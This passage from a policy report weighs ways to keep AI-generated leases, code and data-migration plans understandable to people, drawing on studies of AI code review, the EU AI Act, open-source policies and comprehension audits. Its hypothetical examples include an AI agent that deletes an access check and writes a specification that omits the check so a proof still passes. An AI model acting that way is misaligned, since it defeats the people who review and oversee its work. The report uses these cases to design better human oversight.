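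It is weaker for the bakery, because no software company will build a model of one oven lease. The owner's AI assistant could build one from the text, but it might misread a clause, and the leasing company wouldn't have to honour the result. A program from the company itself could be binding. For the renewal clause, it might look like this:

```
def owed_after_notice(day):
    if window_opens <= day <= window_closes:
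        return 0
    return 36 * monthly_price
```

The owner wouldn't need to read this code, because her assistant could run it for every day of the year and show her where the amount jumps. At $200 a month, missing the window by a day would cost her $7,200. Unlike a smart contract, this program doesn't move money, so a court could correct a mistake before anyone paid. But it could cover only terms that reduce to dates, amounts and clear conditions, not whether the bakery had taken "reasonable care" of the oven.

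### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can look for problems that nobody has specified, but its approval is an opinion rather than a proof. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied projects that already used AI reviewers. In 55.4% of the review conversations about particular lines, AI agents were reviewing human-written code, while in only 2.3% people were reviewing code written by agents.

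*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what happens when projects adopt AI reviewers, covering 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. It compares the time before any AI reviewer took part with later periods, first with language models that only commented on the code and then with agents that could also run tools and look up the project's context. It measures speed as the number of days from submission to decision per 1,000 lines of changed code.

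| How projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per 1,000 lines before AI | Change once agents took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Heavily, starting with language models | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Heavily, but only once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Reviews became faster by this measure in most projects, but not better. Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs of a poor review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. They found at least one in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone, depending on the period and type of project, and in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI.

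This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it sounds. Most of the increase came from one warning sign, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It applied to 16% of reviews by people alone and to an average of 53% of those involving agents. A project that has one AI tool review everything will trigger it even if the reviews are excellent. None of the six signs measures how many bugs the reviewers caught.

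The gain in speed is uncertain too, because it depends on the size of the change. A two-day review takes 10 days per 1,000 lines if the change has 200 lines, but only 4 if it has 500. Zhong and colleagues found that projects tended to use agents on larger changes, so some of the improvement may reflect the size of the changes rather than faster reviews.

In the study's faster kinds of agent review, agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of pull requests, and a person then typically added one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. That reviewer had relied on the agent's summary for the most important part of the review.

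AI reviewers may also be better at finding small problems than serious ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but no additional serious defects, and it recommends that people keep control of the main decisions. If that result holds for current models, an AI reviewer might find minor issues in the clinic's 3,000 lines and still miss the deleted access check.

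None of these studies tests whether AI reviewers miss the same errors that AI authors make. If they do, review could be much less effective. For example, if a coding agent makes 100 errors and an AI reviewer normally catches 80%, 20 get through. But if 40 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it may catch none of those and 80% of the other 60, or 48, so 52 would get through.

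A reviewer built on a different model might share fewer of the agent's misunderstandings. Giving the reviewer the clinic's original request instead of the agent's description of its work might also help. To test whether a different model helps, the clinic's software supplier could collect agent-written code in which people later found errors and have two AI reviewers check it, one built on the agent's model and one on a different model. If the reviewers caught 60% and 75% of the errors, the supplier would need about 150 errors for each reviewer to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

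### What a certificate leaves to people

Many goals have no formal specification. No program can confirm that a lease is fair or that a plan won't annoy the charity's donors. But somebody can often specify part of what matters:

| Artifact | What a program could confirm | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's lease | No one-day delay costs more than 10% of the oven's price | Whether the monthly price is reasonable |
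| The clinic's code | Only staff at a record's site can open it | Whether a visiting doctor needs an exception |
| The charity's plan | Every deletion comes after a check of the new copy | Whether that check is good enough |

The charity's plan also shows how a valid proof can give false reassurance. If the agent moves the deletion to after the comparison of record totals, the plan meets the specification and a checker would approve it. But the comparison would still pass a copy with no addresses.

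The risk is greater if one AI system writes both the code and the specification. A system that treats the site check as unnecessary will probably leave it out of both, and the proof will then succeed. The clinic can reduce this risk by having someone else write the specification and then testing it. The developer could write five bad versions of the access function, including one without the site check, and confirm that the checker rejects all five.

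Someone also has to be accountable for the result. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners how they review code written by people and by AI. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 29.3% of them when AI had written the code and for 14.6% when a person had. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block AI-written code and 19.4% would block human-written code. These figures describe what practitioners said they would do, and the evidence on overloaded reviewers suggests that many do less in practice.

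The SEC's final rules from 2014 left out the payment program but required the chief executive to sign a certification of the disclosures and the structure of the deal for securities sold through a faster registration process. A checker can confirm far more steps than an executive could, but only the executive can be fired or made to pay damages.

The clinic could likewise name someone to approve the specification for its access rules. That approval would mean little if the specification ran to 40 pages of logical notation, because the person would be signing something they hadn't understood. A cap on length may therefore make more sense for the specification than for the code.

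## Who could impose a limit and how it could be enforced

The clinic can decide who must understand its code, but the bakery's owner has no say in how the leasing company drafts its contracts. Lawmakers, courts, software projects and AI developers have begun to write rules about who must understand AI output or take responsibility for it, but very few of these rules limit the output itself.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

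The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These are used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring and law enforcement (Annex III), or built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I).

In the official text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's website, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that human overseers can notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

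All these duties concern the system and the people who run it. If the leasing company's drafting system counted as high-risk, one of the company's employees would have to be able to interpret the 48-page lease. The company could then send it to the bakery unchanged, because the bakery's owner is neither the deployer nor the overseer.

The three invented systems probably would not count as high-risk anyway, because neither annex covers drafting business leases, writing office software or moving a charity's database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also clarifies that software meant only for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation is not a safety component of a product.

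The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for human oversight. The amending regulation gives late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also softens a general duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding.

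Article 50 of the EU AI Act does regulate AI output itself. Since 2 August 2026, it has required deployers who publish AI-generated text on a matter of public interest without human review or editorial control to disclose that the text is AI-generated, as the European Commission explains. A newspaper can avoid the notice by having an editor review the text, so the rule encourages human review without requiring it. A similar rule for contracts could require the leasing company to disclose on page 1 of a lease that nobody at the company has read it.

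Such a notice might not make readers more careful, though. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Each decision concerned a single revision, so the effect of complexity could be larger or smaller in a change to 70 files. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that complexity leads reviewers to miss errors.

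### Rules that make a person answer

US federal courts hold a person responsible for a document, whatever tool wrote it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing, certifying that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the arguments have a basis in law. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Federal appeals courts also limit complexity by capping a main brief at 13,000 words.

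Rule 11 works partly because a judge and an opposing lawyer read the filing, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for mistakes. Nobody reviews the bakery's contract that way before the owner signs it, so a signature from the leasing company's lawyer would protect her much less.

The Linux kernel project has a comparable rule for code. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), contributors must disclose AI assistance, and a person, not an AI agent, must add the line that certifies a submission.

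AI developers can also shape how the model behaves. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to put heavy weight on keeping its work legible to people when it helps develop AI. The constitution doesn't set a threshold that an outsider could check. Some products also have features meant to teach users. Claude Code has a setting that leaves small pieces of the program for the user to write, and ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *Vibe Coding* points out that nobody has evaluated whether either feature closes the gap in understanding.

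### What software projects demand of contributors

Open-source projects have written more rules on AI output than anyone else because their maintainers receive so much of it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that after AI adoption, one-time contributors sent projects 5.84% more pull requests a week than expected. The share of these requests that maintainers merged was 18.18% lower than expected.

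Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 policies on AI use, mostly from popular projects on GitHub. About 83% permit or encourage AI-written code and 15% forbid it. Two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, which usually means the contributor must review, test or be able to explain the change. Nearly half require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43% state that the human contributor is accountable.

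Policies on AI contributions rarely contain anything like a complexity ceiling. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 91 let maintainers close a pull request with little or no review, and 39 let them ban the contributor. Six require approval before someone submits a change. Only three limit the number of pull requests, such as Kilo Code's rule that a contributor should have no more than three open at a time. None of the ten kinds of measure caps the size of a single change.

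Maintainers can manage without a numerical limit because they can refuse changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which reviewers were willing to spend time on AI-written changes that had a narrow scope, a reason that fitted the project, checks beyond the automatic tests and an identifiable owner. A contributor who leaves these out leaves the reviewer to supply them. The bakery's owner could also refuse a confusing lease, but she needs an oven, and the next company's lease may be no clearer.

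There is little evidence on whether the policies work. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) tried to account for them in a study of 316 projects, but only seven had a policy in force. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted a policy had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. Code quality also differed. These are associations, and projects that write a policy may have been more careful from the start. More disclosure also doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the code better.

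### Making someone explain the work

A comprehension gate stops an artifact from going into use until a responsible person has explained it. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, collected versions of this idea from 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners. One proposal is that at least one person must fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. Another is an agent that quizzes the developer about the code and blocks the change until the answers are good enough. A simpler personal rule is never to generate more than one can review in a sitting, so the limit depends on the reader. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a student who rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it.

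The reason for a gate is that people can produce working code without understanding it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), one participant passed all 13 tests using an AI assistant but then scored 5 out of 13 on questions about the code. The participant described the work as copying and pasting the first solution.

Asking developers "do you understand this?" would be a weak safeguard. They do seem to have some sense of the problem, since those in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues generally rated their understanding of generated code lower than that of their own code, in line with the measured results. But in the earlier Scalabrino data, people claimed to understand code far more often than they could answer every question about it. The clinic should therefore ask a question with a checkable answer, such as "After this change, who can open a record from another site?" To answer that,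 a developer would probably look for the deleted check.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, turn the gate into a formal inspection for AI companies. Their proposed audit works like this:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the team.
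2. They call a meeting at short notice, so the team can't learn the work just for the audit.
3. The team answers questions for up to about 90 minutes without help from AI. No one person has to know everything, but somebody has to be able to explain each important aspect.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. Repeated failures cost the team its authority to release anything.

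Individuals wouldn't face discipline for failing, which should make them readier to admit what they don't know.

The auditors can't examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share *f* of all work would fail and the auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

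| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Spot checks can therefore reveal a team that routinely approves work it doesn't understand, but they are much worse at catching a single dangerous change. If the clinic merges 60 pull requests a month and one of them exposes patient records, 17 random audits would include it only 28% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors look for warning signs as well, which should improve the odds.

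No company has published results from such audits, so their effect on errors is unknown. People might give auditors better answers because they prepare better explanations, but still miss as many mistakes as before. A company could test this by planting errors in the work of teams that face audits and teams that don't, then comparing how many each group catches.

### Choices a rule-maker has to make

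Rule-makers first have to decide which artifacts a rule covers, because covering everything would waste readers' time on trivial work. It is better to base that decision on the stakes, whether the damage can be undone and how many people rely on the artifact than on its length. Practitioners quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues single out login systems, payments, data deletion and database migrations as work that needs strong human ownership. *Vibe Coding* reports that Amazon made a similar choice with a 90-day requirement that two people review changes to about 335 critical systems.

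The rule must also name the reader, who should normally be the person who has to act on the artifact. Sometimes naming two readers is better, such as the charity's manager, who knows its donors, and a database administrator.

Another choice is who loses if nobody has tested the artifact. If the bakery had to prove that the lease was unreadable, it would have to pay for a test with readers to dispute the lease of a single oven. The leasing company can spread that cost over all its customers, at about 80 cents each in the earlier example. It also decides the lease's wording, so there is good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, at least for contracts that many small customers sign.

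The choice between approving artifacts in advance and spot-checking them later depends mostly on whether the damage can be undone. Spot checks can be enough for renewals, because a company can refund a customer after a bad one. Prior approval makes more sense when a mistake could show a medical record to a clinic receptionist who shouldn't see it, because the clinic can't reverse the disclosure. But prior approval causes delay, and reviewers who have too much to approve start approving work without checking it.

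A rule would need to exempt experts, or it would stop them from using complicated work they understand. The exemption should depend on a demonstrated skill or a named adviser, not on wealth, as the Belgian opt-out does. A hotel chain could accept the 48-page lease if its own lawyer confirmed in writing that she had reviewed it.

For the three running examples, the choices might look like this:

| Choice | Bakery's lease | Clinic's code | Charity's plan |
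|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Leases offered to 100 or more small businesses | Changes to logins, access rules or payments | Plans with a step that nobody can undo |
| Reader | A small-business owner with one hour | A developer who didn't direct the agent | The office manager, with 20 minutes |
| Who must show that it is readable | The leasing company | The person who submits the change | The supplier of the agent |
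| When the check happens | Before the template goes out, then by sample | Before every merge | Just before each irreversible step |
| Expert exemption | The customer's own lawyer signs off | None | A database administrator approves the full list |
| After a breach | The renewal doesn't bind the customer | The change is undone and the agent loses its right to submit | The agent has no permission to delete anything |

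A regulator could require any company that leases to customers in the country to make sure people can understand its leases. The company would show this by testing whether readers find errors planted in them.

The clinic can introduce its own gate, but its only developer would be both author and examiner. It could pay an outside developer to hear the explanations. If six pull requests a month affect patient records and each takes an hour at $60, that would cost $360 a month. A privacy regulator might still have to require this, because patients bear much of the harm from a leak and have no say in the clinic's budget.

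The charity can act without a law by withholding permissions itself and asking its supplier for the one-page summary before it buys. A small charity may not know to ask, so a standard set by suppliers or a charity regulator would help.

### Getting buyers to enforce the rule

A government agency would struggle to inspect millions of leases. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a registration system for the most advanced AI models that suggests a way to share the work. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it. A business that bought access without checking the registration would face a penalty, just as employers already do if they don't check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Because every buyer would have to check, the government could quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

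Something similar might work for leases, because leasing companies often sell their contracts to banks, which then collect the payments. If a bank couldn't collect on a renewal unless the lease had been tested on readers and passed, it would ask for the result before buying. A leasing company that skipped the test would then lose financing, even if no inspector visited. The same method would do little for the clinic's code, because nobody buys it.

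### Liability for harm

Both liability and rules about results would leave producers free to write at any length. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out four questions that help decide between liability and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

The best argument for liability is that the leasing company knows its customers and its ovens, and a regulator doesn't. If the company had to pay for every loss its lease caused, it would look for the cheapest way to prevent losses, whether that was a shorter contract, a reminder email or dropping the renewal. It would also have a reason to avoid new tricks that no regulator had listed.

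This works only if the company expects to pay for most of the harm. Suppose 500 customers miss the notice window and each pays $7,200 for an unwanted renewal. The company collects $3.6 million. If only 2% of those customers sue and win their money back, it returns $72,000 and keeps the rest. To remove the profit, courts would have to award each of them 50 times their loss. In general, the award has to equal the harm divided by the chance that the company pays, and courts seldom multiply damages by that much. A case brought on behalf of all 500 customers would be a simpler solution.

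Timing can also defeat liability. If the bakery's first term lasts three years, the owner discovers the renewal long after the leasing company wrote the lease. By then, the record of how page 31 was written could be gone, because even deployers of high-risk systems only have to keep logs for six months unless another law requires longer.

The clinic's case is even harder, because thousands of patients share the harm and may never learn of it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI research, where a flaw in the code can carry over into a model trained with it. People may be unable to detect the flaw, and fixing it may require retraining the model. Liability has little effect on harms like these unless someone has kept a record linking the damage to its source.

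### Rules about results

An outcome rule states a result that the producer must achieve or avoid. This lets people check the result without reading the artifact. A regulator could count how many leasing customers try to cancel in the month after the notice window closes. If 300 out of 10,000 do, many of them probably didn't understand the renewal, even if nobody sues. The clinic could search its access log for records opened from the wrong site, and the charity could practise restoring its database from a backup.

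For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents. They describe an emerging approach called regenerative software, in which a team keeps the specifications and tests and has an agent rebuild the program whenever necessary. This removes the need to understand any particular version of the code, but someone still has to understand what the tests don't cover.

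Outcome rules work best when the harm is easy to name, shows up quickly and happens often enough to count. Late cancellations meet all three conditions, but a lost database fails the last one, because the charity may move its records only once in ten years, which is too rarely to learn from a failure rate. The access log is useful only if someone thinks to search it for that pattern.

### Where a limit has the advantage

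A limit on complexity applies before harm occurs, and nobody has to predict what the harm will be. This gives limits an advantage over the alternatives when damage is irreversible, appears years later, or falls on so many people that none of them has a reason to sue.

That advantage depends on three conditions. Somebody must have the time and skill to read the simpler version, the limit must be based on a measure that tracks what readers miss, and simplifying must not remove too much of what makes the work useful. The experiment with 385 developers supports the second condition in general, but it doesn't support any particular limit on lines or pages.

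A limit can also make liability easier to establish. A judge can trace the bakery's loss to a clause more easily in a five-page lease, and a court could use the clinic's record of who explained a change to see who had approved it. For the charity, though, even a quick and certain payout would be a poor substitute for prevention. Its supplier might refund the price of the software or pay for staff time, but the money wouldn't recover the donors' names.
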